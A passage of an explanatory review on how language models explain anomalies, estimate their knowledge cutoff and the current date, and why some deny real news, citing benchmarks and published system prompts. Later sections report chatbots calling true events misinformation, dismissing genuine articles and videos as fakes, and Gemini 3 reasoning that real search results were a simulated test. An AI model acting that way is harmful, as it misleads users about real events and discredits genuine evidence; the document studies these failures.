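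One example is a mystery about a stolen book. GPT-5.6-Luna blamed a character called Rusty, partly because the thief had left a note in chapter 16, a chapter Rusty was known to care about. It then fitted the later clues to him. In another run, the model considered who controlled the book's hiding place and correctly named Uncle Ezra. The first answer resembles explaining an orange sky at noon as a sunset, because one striking detail fits and the model doesn't check the rest. Written reasoning is not a reliable record of what happens inside a model, so these comparisons show what accompanies an error, not necessarily what causes it.

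#### More reasoning is not always better

The models were less accurate when they reasoned for longer. On short questions, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5 per cent of the time when it reasoned in two steps and 53.1 per cent when it used eight. Gemini-3.8-Flash's accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent at six steps to 47.9 per cent at twelve. Harder questions probably lead to longer reasoning, so shortening it would not necessarily have improved these answers.

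A few steps of reasoning can greatly improve a model's score. On the longest questions, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 27.5 per cent when it answered directly and 85.8 per cent when it reasoned in three or four steps, but only 33.3 per cent with eight. On short questions, Gemma-4-31B's score rose from 18.4 per cent with one step to 78.6 per cent with six. Reasoning helped most when the answer followed from a chain of stated facts, and it often hurt when the model had to invent a hypothesis. On UNcommonsense, for example, it lowered Gemma-4-31B's score from 66.0 to 58.0 per cent. Explaining the orange sky requires both deduction and a hypothesis, since a model has to work out that the sun is high at noon and also think of smoke.

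#### Noticing a change without finding its cause

Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, separated noticing that something is wrong from finding out why. Their test, Elenchos, uses formal systems such as the lambda calculus, a minimal language for defining and applying functions. A model gets the normal rules and a second system whose rules may have been secretly changed, and has to say whether any were changed and which ones. Frontier and mid-tier models often recognised that the system was different but struggled to identify the change. When several changes interacted, they often found only some of them. Longer reasoning improved results modestly, though the researchers call this finding preliminary.

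The ability that models showed in Elenchos is enough for a model to respond that something unusual has happened, even if it can't tell exactly what. But those models had been warned that the rules might have changed. A user who asks about an odd file date gives no such warning, and a model that assumes everything is normal may never look for a change.

### Why familiar causes win

Learning to predict text can push a model toward usual explanations, since most texts about orange skies are about sunrise and sunset. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested how strong such a preference can be by checking whether models assign a higher probability to unlikely events than to impossible ones.

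They compared sentences that differ in a single word, such as these endings to "The cure for the disease was discovered by the…":

| Ending | Could it happen? | Is it typical? | Is the word related to cures and diseases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| patient | Yes | No | Yes |
| guest | Yes | No | No |
| medication | No | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No | No |

A guest could discover a cure, but a medication could not, because only a living thing can discover something. The researchers counted a model as correct when it gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. They used 154 pairs of sentences for each comparison in English and 57 in Mandarin. The 35 models came from families such as Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but have not had the further training that turns them into chat assistants.

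The models generally gave "doctor" a higher probability than an impossible ending. They did worse when the possible ending was unusual, and worse still when the impossible ending was also related to the topic. When "guest" was compared with the impossible "medication", every model gave "medication" the higher probability at least half the time. The pattern was the same in Mandarin.

Larger models had the same problem. The researchers ran the English comparisons on the Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, using copies saved at different stages of training. The models tended to improve with training on the other comparisons, but on the "guest" and "medication" comparison they never did better than chance, and the larger ones, if anything, got worse.

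"Medication" has an advantage because it is associated with cures and diseases, and a low sun has the same advantage in a question about an orange sky. But the experiment measured the probability of sentences, not the quality of explanations, so it doesn't show that a chatbot will choose the low sun. All its impossible events involved lifeless things doing what only living things can do. Common words also had an advantage over rare ones, which the researchers recognise as a possible complication. Later training, or reasoning before answering, could correct such a tendency in a base model.

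A model may also encode more about whether an event is possible than its word probabilities show, since the probability of a sentence depends on many other things. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, therefore compared the numbers inside models as they processed pairs of sentences, such as one about chilling a drink with snow (improbable) and one about chilling it with fire (impossible). For each pair, they recorded these numbers at the final full stop and subtracted those for the impossible sentence from those for the improbable one. Averaging the differences gave a direction from impossible to improbable. In a new pair, they classified the sentence further along that direction as the improbable one.

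In models with at least two billion parameters, this method sorted sentences at least as well as sentence probabilities did, and sometimes much better. It kept its advantage on deliberately misleading pairs like those in the Michaelov experiment, such as a pair in which either a traveller or a microscope funds scientific research. The distinction between improbable and impossible events developed last, appearing later in training and in larger models than easier distinctions such as probable versus impossible. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that changing a model's internal state along these directions changes the text it writes, so the model probably uses them when writing.

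Together, the two studies suggest that a model can contain the information that an explanation is impossible and still give it a high probability. If so, the low sun answer may occur because the model fails to use information about the noon sun, not because it lacks it. Asking a model to check its explanation against the time of day could then help. But both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and neither tested the models behind today's chatbots. The largest model in the second study had 13 billion parameters.

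### Real events and "none of the others"

*SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that tests how more recent models weigh causes, with 2,831 questions built from news reports of events between 2016 and 2025. Each question names an event and offers four possible answers. The model also gets about twenty news articles on the topic, some of them irrelevant, and must choose the direct cause or causes. For a flood, the right answer would be heavy rain and not a warming climate, even if the climate made such rain more likely.

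GPT-4, from 2023, scored 68.7 per cent on a sample of 200 questions and 70.4 per cent when it read summaries instead of the full articles. Newer models have done better. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Karafyllis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the final 612 questions, and all three scored between 90 and 92 per cent. AbductionBench tested still newer models on fifty questions from the same source, but used a different measure, F1, which penalises both missed causes and wrong ones. Gemma-4-31B scored highest, at 88.4 per cent.

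Karafyllis and colleagues won the competition with a score of 95 per cent, but the last few points had little to do with inferring causes. Some questions listed the same option twice, and many events appeared in several questions. The team wrote eight rules that used these quirks to make a model's answers consistent, which raised Claude's score from 90.4 to 95.2 per cent. These rules would not help with a user's question about a strange sky, which has no such quirks.

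The team also examined the mistakes of 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 400 practice questions. There were 42 questions that no model got exactly right. In 18 of these, the models picked one link in a chain of causes and left out the rest. In 11 they favoured the most recent event over the conditions that made the outcome possible, and in 9 they favoured a dramatic, newsworthy cause over a less dramatic one. Models from different companies tended to make the same mistakes, so the researchers suspect that similar training text is the cause.

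The 14 models left out correct causes 1,389 times and added wrong ones only 52 times. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *uir-cis at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, report the opposite problem. Their models trained to follow instructions chose too many causes, because wrong options matched associations the models had learned even when the articles did not support those options. The prompts may explain some of the disagreement, because Karafyllis and colleagues told their models to choose several causes only if each had strong evidence and would have been enough by itself, which discourages choosing many. The answer key is also debatable in places, since the three people who judged the causes agreed only moderately (0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

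#### Choosing the catch-all

Some of the questions include the option "None of the others are correct causes", a version of the catch-all hypothesis that the organisers added to test whether models will abstain. In one item, the event to be explained is an estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs that AI could automate 300 million jobs. The other options are that OpenAI released ChatGPT Plus and later GPT-4 Turbo, that the programming site Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT, and that OpenAI launched a test version of its image generator DALL-E 2. All three are about AI, but the answer key rejects them as direct causes of the estimate. The correct answer is therefore "none", though a model that only matches topics would choose one of the other three.

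It is hard to tell how well models do on such items, because neither Cao and colleagues nor the winning team reports a separate score for them. They may also be easier than they look. Karafyllis and colleagues had the answers to 2,219 questions, and they count 324 with a "none" option and 324 with "none" as the correct answer. If both counts are right, "none" was correct every time it appeared, and a system could have learned to choose it whenever it was offered. However, they also write that every question had such an option, which contradicts the first count.

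The scoring doesn't reward doubt either. Blank and wrong answers both score zero, so guessing can't lower a model's score. The winning team's prompt instructed the model to pick the best-supported option if it was uncertain. Choosing "none" is also easier for a model than saying that it can't find out what caused a real event, because it only has to reject three stated causes, with news articles to help.

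Models also differ in how readily they commit to an answer. In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, Louapre (2026) had 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1, play Eleusis, a card game in which players work out a secret rule. The paper placed the models on a scale from overcautious to reckless. A tendency to answer too soon or too late may therefore be specific to a particular model, so results from one company's model may not apply to another's.

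A system that has to name a cause without evidence may attribute the problem to a faulty observation. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote itself lessons after failing a task. The researchers damaged the record of what had happened, which removed the evidence about where the task went wrong. The system still had to give a cause, and it concluded that its tools' output could not be trusted. It was right that the record was damaged, but that was not why the task had failed. Its lessons were about distrusting records and could not help it with later tasks.

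### Whether models infer causes at all

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that models only appear to perform abduction. Human writing is full of explanations, so a model trained to predict it produces text in the form of an explanation and "outputs typical causes for typical effects observed in the training data". Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thick engine oil and add that the battery is more likely. According to the paper, it adds this because people usually end such answers that way, not because it has compared the two causes.

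They suggest that a model draws explanations from something like a statistical prior, which it cannot check against the world without extra tools. They therefore expect it to do well when the usual cause is the right one, and to stick with an obvious but wrong explanation in unusual cases. They also expect it to explain too much, which they call "over-abduction". A person might say that they need more information, but a model will often guess, because it was built to produce plausible continuations.

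Several of the results fit this account. Gemini's belief in a wrong clock and the invented reasons for students' bad nights look like over-abduction. The base models preferred "medication" to "guest", which shows familiar associations outweighing what was possible. In the cyberattack cases, most first guesses stayed the same despite all the later evidence.

Other results fit less well with the idea that models rely on a store of typical causes. GPT-5.6-Luna explained most of the unlikely outcomes in UNcommonsense, which was designed so that the typical cause would not be enough to explain them. On NeuLR, a logical reasoning test in which the model must derive the explanation from stated facts, writing out the reasoning raised Qwen-3.5-4B's score from 13.3 to 68.0 per cent. A store of typical causes would not by itself produce such a gain. Lepori and colleagues' finding also suggests that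 a model's internal state can separate the possible from the impossible better than a count of familiar phrases would.

Floridi and colleagues respond to successes like these by arguing that a model may do well on a reasoning test because it has seen many similar problems, as a student can learn to solve exam questions by studying worked examples. They add that when a model writes out its reasoning, it is still predicting one piece of text after another. They also point to cases in which a small change to a puzzle makes a model fail, which would be strange if it had understood the original. These failures are fair evidence against particular claims of understanding. But if they can attribute every success to pattern matching and every failure to a lack of reasoning, no test score could count against their view.

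The argument also relies on how a model produces its output, which doesn't settle what the model computes along the way. A person who speaks one word at a time may still have worked out the answer first. Floridi and colleagues accept that a model asked for a possible cause of smoke will say "fire" because it has learned a causal relation, not just because the two words often appear together. They object that it learned the relation from language, without ever having seen a fire. For someone asking about an orange sky at noon, whether the model has seen a fire matters less than whether it notices that the time of day rules out a sunset, and a model could do that from text alone.

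The practical claim, that models choose typical causes more often than the evidence justifies, can therefore be tested without settling the philosophical one. The results support it for the base models of 2025, and for some current models when evidence arrives gradually. They don't show that every current model does this when the anomaly is stated plainly, and the UNcommonsense scores suggest that the best ones often don't. The paper was written when GPT-5.1 was OpenAI's leading model, and its claims don't extend to later systems that work differently.

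### What the tests leave out

Almost all of these tests assume that the model can find the answer. Selection tests include the true cause among the options, and generation tests compare the model's answer with an explanation somebody has already written. Even in Elenchos, the hidden change comes from a fixed list of types. None of these tests includes an event, such as a fire, that happened after the model's training data ended.

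Few tests of this ability measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Salimi and colleagues compare what 25 published test formats score, including ABD, in which a model finds exceptions to default rules in small logical worlds, and Black Swan, which uses videos of unpredictable events. Only MolQuest, which tests whether a model can work out the structure of molecules, scores this match. In most of the others, a confident wrong answer and "I don't know" would both score zero.

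The study of students' phone data penalised unsupported causes, but a model could score well by saying very little. A test for unseen events would also need to reward identifying the right kind of cause. In the orange sky example, it would give credit for "smoke, probably from a wildfire", give further credit for saying that the particular fire is unknown, and deduct marks for naming the Cedar Ridge Fire.

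The scoring in the news competition partly rewards models for not guessing. An answer with any wrong cause scores zero, while one that gives only some of the correct causes earns half a mark. Suppose the correct causes were smoke and a particular fire. A model that answered "smoke from the Cedar Ridge Fire" would score zero if that was the wrong fire, and one that answered "smoke" would get half a mark. But the second model would still lose half a mark for not naming a fire it had no way of knowing about.

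## Whether a model knows when its knowledge ends

According to the good answer about the orange sky, the fire probably started after June 2020. Models have trouble with all three steps needed to produce that answer: estimating roughly when their knowledge ends, identifying today's date, and accounting for the gap between the two when the question mentions neither.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

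A company usually states one cutoff date for a model, but the model's knowledge of a subject can be years older. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date that its knowledge of that source actually matches. The paper measures this using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, which is usually low for text the model has seen many times.

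"Dated Data" tested language models on monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was the month whose versions it predicted best. For three models trained on the Pile dataset, that month was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. For RedPajama it was in 2019, although its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

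Old text can make a model's knowledge less current than the date of its training data suggests, in two ways. A web crawl from 2023 includes many pages that have not changed since 2019, some of them copies of Wikipedia articles. Developers try to delete duplicates, but their software often misses versions that differ slightly, so old versions of an article can outnumber the newest one. FalconRW's training data excluded wikipedia.org, but the model was still best at predicting Wikipedia text from about January 2020, because other sites had copied the articles.

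For models trained on the Pile, perplexity on New York Times articles rose in early 2020, when the Pile's web pages end. The cutoff is simpler for news because events can't be reported before they happen, whereas an article about Liverpool has a different version every month, and the training data can include old ones. A model can therefore know last year's news and still give tax advice that is three years out of date.

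These models are old, but current ones have a similar problem. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many of the country's local units into others. Most models with knowledge of the reform still answered using the old divisions unless the question mentioned the reform. This may be because much more text describes the old divisions.

This matters for anomalies because the user often can't name the event behind them. Someone in Vietnam might ask why a delivery form shows the wrong province, without knowing that a reform changed the province. A model could attribute the discrepancy to a typing error even if it learned about the reform in training, because the user didn't mention it.

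#### Finding the drop

Measuring perplexity requires a model's word probabilities, which companies often don't provide. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) instead tests models with questions about the news. The researchers started with about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a model draft about 8,400 questions, and kept the 1,713 whose answers nobody could reasonably have predicted. One question is who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The questions cover the whole period, with about seven per week.

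The researchers told each model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 2 by comparing them with a reference answer. Two people also scored the answers to 500 of the questions, and their scores agreed closely with the model's (0.81 and 0.83 out of 1). An algorithm called PELT then sorted the scores by date and searched for points where the average changed. It adds a point only if the improvement in fit outweighs a fixed penalty, so nobody has to choose the number of drops in advance.

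| Model | Cutoff stated by the company | Measured drops | Questions declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

Grok-4's knowledge comes closest to having a sharp cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main part of its training may have ended in early 2023, with smaller additions later. But the model declined to answer 29 per cent of the questions in the first period and 47 per cent in the second, so greater caution about recent events might explain some of the fall between those periods.

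The last column matters more to users than the exact dates. Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always declined to answer questions about events after its data ended. GPT-OSS-120B attempted about two thirds of them, and its average score for the whole period was 0.19. A model that attempts such news questions will probably also name a fire that isn't in its training data.

Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help much. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year before the stated and measured dates, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its measured drop. Models have little information about their cutoffs because most of their training text predates them.

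Even the measured cutoff dates are probably too late for many anomalies. They come from questions about news stories that ten outlets had covered on average. A model's knowledge of small fires or obscure software faults is likely to become sparse sooner, because fewer people write about them.

### What year a model takes it to be

A model that can state its cutoff still needs today's date to work out how much it has missed. Without a date, it may not even treat a question as being about the present. A person asked "Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?" would take "December" to mean the most recent one. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was asked for a one-word answer to that question, it answered "Yes". It also answered that mammoths were still alive in December and that Adolf Hitler ruled Germany on 7 December.

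When a question leaves out the year, a model seems to choose one that fits the other words. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. When asked whether the people ruling Germany on 7 December were Nazis, with no year given, GPT-4.1 gave "yes" a probability of 100 per cent. For 12 December, the probability was only 20 per cent. Several other models, including versions of Claude and Gemini, made similar mistakes. The test was informal, though, and one-word answers leave no room to state an assumption. When GPT-4.1 could write a full sentence, it usually made clear that it was describing the past. "Why was the sky orange on Wednesday?" also leaves out the year, but there is no famous event of that description for a model to confuse it with.

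#### Two measures of the current year

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's idea of the present in two ways. The associative current year comes from grammar. They gave the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and recorded the probability of each verb that could come next. "Was" implies that 1960 is in the past, while "will" would imply that it is still to come. They repeated this for every year from 1950 to 2050 and took the first year y for which

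P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will)

after the words "In y there". That is the year at which the model stops writing about the past.

The researchers tested 13 base models, which lack a chatbot's later training. The associative year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. Estimates from the perplexity method in *Dated Data* were off by 2.71 years. The researchers also tried to recover the current year from the models' knowledge of facts, but neither of their two tests gave a clear result.

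The associative year depends on the training text. OLMo2, an open model with public training data, was trained first on a large general collection and then on a smaller selected one. In the one-billion-parameter version, the associative year was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second. Counting which verbs followed "In [year] there" in each collection gave 2020 and 2024.

A model's declarative current year is the year it gives when prompted for the current year. The researchers averaged the answers to ten prompts, such as a request for a story that starts with the current year. The small OLMo2 base model's answers averaged 2011 and varied by about 15 years from prompt to prompt.

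That changed with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions from example conversations. The model then consistently answered 2023. To find out why, the researchers repeated the training with altered examples. When they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, the model still answered consistently, but with 2021. When they added 200 to every year in the examples, it answered 2223. So fine-tuning teaches a model to give one consistent answer, and the years in the examples largely determine which one.

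This might explain why Gemini 2.5 kept giving the year as 2024 even though its training data ran to January 2025. If most of the dated examples in its fine-tuning came from 2024, it would have learned to give that year. Google has not published those examples, so this is only a guess.

#### Telling a model the date

A possible remedy is to put the date in the system prompt, the instructions a company places before the user's first message. van Adrichem and colleagues told models "The current year is" followed by each year from 1900 to 2250. A version of the small OLMo2 that had seen such a system prompt during fine-tuning stated the right year in 94.6 per cent of cases, but its associative year matched the year in the prompt in only six of the 351 cases (1.7 per cent).

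The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave, so all six matches were close to the year the model had learned in training. When the prompt gave the year as 2041, the model still switched from past to future tense at 2024.

Some larger models did better. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the year correctly, and its associative year matched in 53.3 per cent of cases. No other model reached 40 per cent. Qwen3.5-9B also always stated the correct year, but its associative year matched in only 1.1 per cent of cases. Changing a model's parameters directly could move either the stated year or the associative year, but no single edit moved both.

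Most of these target years are also far from what a real user would need. Companies want a model to accept that it is one or two years later than its data suggests, not that it is 1900. The small OLMo2 did switch its verbs at 2029 when the prompt gave that as the current year, so modest shifts can sometimes work. The largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, and verb choice is only a small sign of how a model reasons.

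Even so, the results suggest how a model can repeat today's date correctly and then explain an event as if it were still the year its data ended. The year it states depends on fine-tuning, and a prompt can easily change it. Much of what it writes next depends on associations from earlier training, which may hardly change. So asking a chatbot what year it is doesn't test whether it will use the date in its explanations.

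Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing explanations in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*. They told models to answer as if their knowledge ended at some earlier date. Some questions asked directly about an event after that date, while others asked for a prediction that such an event would affect. GPT-4o kept to the earlier date on 64.7 per cent of the direct questions but only 50.5 per cent of the predictions, where the question did not remind it of the date.

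Telling GPT-4o to think step by step made its predictions much worse, at 25.1 per cent, possibly because the extra reasoning brought up more facts from after the cutoff. Having it first restate the cutoff in one short sentence raised the figure to 64.6 per cent. The same sentence helped the other two models. Step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference for gpt-oss-120b.

These models had to ignore information they had learned. A model explaining a new fire has to allow for information missing from its training, which could be easier or harder. Restating the date and the cutoff before answering takes very little extra work, so developers could easily test it on anomalies.

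*ViAdminShift* offers some evidence that a date in the system prompt can help current models. Without a date, 12 of 16 models gave only the old Vietnamese administrative unit in 89 to 100 per cent of their answers. The other four, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, did so in 6 to 70 per cent. Adding a date after the reform lowered the range for those four to 0 to 38 per cent. A date can prompt a model to use what it learned about a change in training, but it doesn't provide information about changes that came later.

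#### Signs of a boundary inside the model

A model might register internally that something lies beyond its knowledge even if its answer doesn't show it. van Adrichem and colleagues looked for such a signal in the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo2 and found a single direction in its activations that separates past years from future ones. When they copied the value for one year into a sentence about another, the verb changed tense to match. The direction also responded to four-digit numbers that were not dates. So the model does have a boundary, but it applies to numbers that look like years, and a question about an orange sky contains no such number.

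*Fresh in memory* (2025) found that a model kept a trace of the order in which it learned things. The researchers fine-tuned the model in six stages, each with its own set of named entities, and then trained simple classifiers on the model's internal numbers. A classifier could tell entities from the first stage from those in the last more than 90 per cent of the time, including entities the classifier had not seen before.

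A developer might use that trace to work out which of a model's facts are old, but it would be less useful for explaining an anomaly. Ordinary training text mixes documents of different ages, so a model may not learn about events in the order they happened. And an event after the cutoff leaves no trace. If the user named a fire, the lack of a trace could itself be a warning, but users who ask why the sky is orange usually can't name the fire.

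### What companies tell their models about the cutoff

Since models can't reliably work out their own cutoff, some companies state it in the system prompt. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) includes the text for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026, which gives the end of January 2026 as the date after which the model can't answer reliably. Claude is to answer as a highly informed person in January 2026 would if they were talking to someone from the current date, which the software fills in.

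When a user mentions something that may have happened after Claude's training cutoff, Claude "often can't know either way" and should say so. Unless it can search, it should neither agree with nor deny the claim. For current facts, such as who holds an office, it should give its latest information, warn that this may be out of date, and direct the user to web search. It should mention the cutoff only when it is relevant.

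This text treats the cutoff as a sharp line. Anthropic also gives January 2026 as the end of Opus 4.7's training data, so the date in the prompt leaves no margin for the last, thinly covered months. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes the same problem's basis in Claude Fable 5.1's documentation, which gives June 2026 as the end of both the training data and reliable knowledge. Extra training on recent text could narrow the gap between the two dates, but the model may still know less about May than a highly informed person in June would.

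#### Supplying an event directly

A company can also tell a model about a particular event. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both because of US export controls, then restored it on 1 July. Claude Opus 5 has a reliable cutoff at the end of May, so it could not have learned this in training. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model the dates and the reason, states that the model knows about the events "only from this notice", and instructs it not to deny that they happened. Willison (2026) quoted the notice on 9 August, and it was still in the prompt after a revision on 9 November.

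The notice solves the problem for one anomaly. If a customer asks why Fable 5 disappeared from the list of models in mid-June, Opus 5 can give the actual cause instead of a typical but wrong explanation, such as a technical fault or a lapsed subscription. But Anthropic could write the notice only because it knew the cause and expected people to ask, and it can't do the same for every fire or server fault.

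#### The shorter wording

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, shortens the general rule but keeps much the same content. Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about later events that it can't verify without search. The prompt also adds a rule about details such as names and figures. If Claude can't verify one, it should say so, and if it has no real basis for one, it should say it doesn't know "rather than guessing". The November prompt for Opus 5 uses the shorter wording without this rule, so Anthropic's instructions differ between models that it offers at the same time.

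The published prompts are also incomplete. Willison found that the Claude app adds other instructions, including some on web search, that Anthropic doesn't publish. The published prompts also don't apply to products that other companies build on Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, so those companies have to supply the date and any rules about the cutoff themselves.

There is less to compare for OpenAI and Google. In April 2026, Willison wrote in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the system prompts of its chat products. The cutoff dates that OpenAI and Google list for developers show how old a model's knowledge is, but not what the companies tell ChatGPT or Gemini to do about it. Meta's Llama 3 models have the current date in their system prompt, but the date alone is not an instruction about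 events after their cutoff.

### What such instructions can fix

Prompt text like Anthropic's should prevent some of the mistakes described so far. A model with today's date in its prompt has good reason not to blame a correct file date on a clock fault. The rule against denying events after a model's training cutoff is also meant to stop it from rejecting real news, although some models treat even the date they are given as hypothetical.

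The rules work best when a user makes a claim about the news. If a user writes that a minister resigned yesterday, the message contains an event and a date, which the model can compare with its cutoff. A question about an anomaly usually contains neither the date nor the cause. The user in San Francisco, for example, reports an orange sky and asks what caused it, so the model has no news story to confirm or deny.

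To apply the rule, the model would first have to infer that the sky is orange today, and then that the cause may have started after the cutoff. A model that attributes the color to a low sun never reaches the second step, because sunsets work the same way every year and give it no reason to think its knowledge is out of date. Anthropic's broadest instruction, to warn the user wherever Claude's knowledge "could be superseded", has the same weakness, because the fact about sunsets has not been superseded.

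A model could also apply the rule of neither confirming nor denying too widely. The rule is sensible for a rumour, but it would be odd to apply it to somebody who is looking out of the window and can see what colour the sky is. If the model withheld judgment on the observation as well as on the cause, it would leave out the useful part of the answer, which is that a sky of that colour at noon points to smoke.

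A model cannot know some causes, such as the reason for a student's bad night, however recent its training data is. The rule in the Fable 5.1 prompt about names and facts covers these cases better because it doesn't depend on a date. For example, it should stop the model from inventing the Cedar Ridge Fire. But it doesn't require the model to test the typical explanation against what the user saw, so an accurate but incomplete answer about sunsets would not break it.

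Anthropic or any other developer could instruct the model in this case to check whether the usual cause fits the details, consider what could have happened since its cutoff, and distinguish the kind of cause from the particular one. The effect would probably vary by model, since the instruction to keep to the evidence about students' unusual days helped some models much more than others.

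## Why models deny the event or call it fiction

A model that denies an event still has to explain the report of it. For instance, it might attribute a report of an orange sky to a filtered photograph. The report might come from a mistake, a hoax, satire or a test of the model, and each of these is a hypothesis with a prior and a likelihood, like any other.

### Denials of real news

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). The version WIRED used had training data up to September 2024.

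ChatGPT also explained why the user might believe the event had happened. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus lists the causes ChatGPT gave: sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and people mistaking sanctions, charges or rhetoric for military action. These are typical explanations for a false rumour, but this report was true.

Perplexity, a search engine that writes its answers with language models, replied that sensational claims about a capture "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". It added that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". That was correct, but information from late 2025 can't show what happened in January 2026. According to Marcus, Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake. When researchers at Columbia's Tow Center repeated the question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched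 the web and gave the right answer.

Chatbots had made similar mistakes in September 2025, after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. CBS News found a dozen posts from the next day in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, said Kirk was alive. Grok also called the FBI's reward offer a "hoax". Perplexity's account on X described the shooting as a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement about it was fabricated. NDTV's *AI Chatbots Fuel Confusion Following Charlie Kirk's Killing* reports that when users shared a genuine video of the shooting, Grok called it a "meme edit" with effects added for comedy.

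Within a few days, Grok both denied that a real killing had happened and named the wrong person as the suspect. CBS News found ten posts with the wrong name, all from before the police had released the right one.

Denials can continue long after the news breaks. Four months after the raid on Caracas, Steven Coleman's *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro* (2026) described an argument with Microsoft's Copilot. Coleman gave it links and screenshots from The New York Times and the US defence department, but Copilot still denied that the sites were real. When Coleman pasted in an account of the capture from Claude, Copilot called it "fictional or hallucinated content that looks like news". *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (In That Howling Infinite, 2026) reproduces a long argument from April with ChatGPT on the same subject. These are single users' accounts,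 so they show that such denials happened but not how common they were.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day early and told it that the year was 2025, but the model denied it. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Karpathy's account. When Karpathy showed the model articles and images from 2025, it accused him of making them with generative AI. It listed "dead giveaways" that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated, and it cited tiny details in Google image search thumbnails as evidence that the thumbnails were fake.

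Karpathy then noticed that the model's search tool was off. Once it could search the web, Gemini accepted the date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that it apologised. Karpathy thought the early version might have had an out-of-date system prompt, which could have led it to believe it was a different year.

Users later saw behaviour that a wrong date can't explain. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, quotes the reasoning that Gemini 3 displayed before its answers. Asked who leads the Department of War, the new name of the US defence department, the model searched and found news from 2026 about a second Trump term. It wrote in its reasoning that this "screams alternate reality or satire to me", then correctly answered that Pete Hegseth leads the department.

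When asked about the vice president hosting Kirk's show from the White House, the model wrote in its reasoning that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and suggested that somebody was testing it. It treated the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. When asked about the most surprising events of 2026, it considered a "miscalibrated system clock", a common explanation that Gemini 2.5 had also given ten months earlier for correct file dates.

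According to the post, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer eventually. Unlike ChatGPT, which denied the news about Maduro, Gemini reported the news while treating it as fiction. A user who reads only the answer may never notice this, but it could matter when the user asks about an anomaly. If someone asks why a bill has gone up, a model that treats a new tax as part of a fictional scenario might report the tax when asked about it, but not use it to explain the bill.

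### Evidence that a hoax would also produce

The articles Karpathy showed the model could have come from a real 2025 or from a user trying to trick it. If the model treats convincing articles as equally likely in both cases, no number of them gives it a reason to change its initial conclusion. The possibility of a test is even harder to rule out, because a careful test would include a plausible date, plausible search results and a plausible user.

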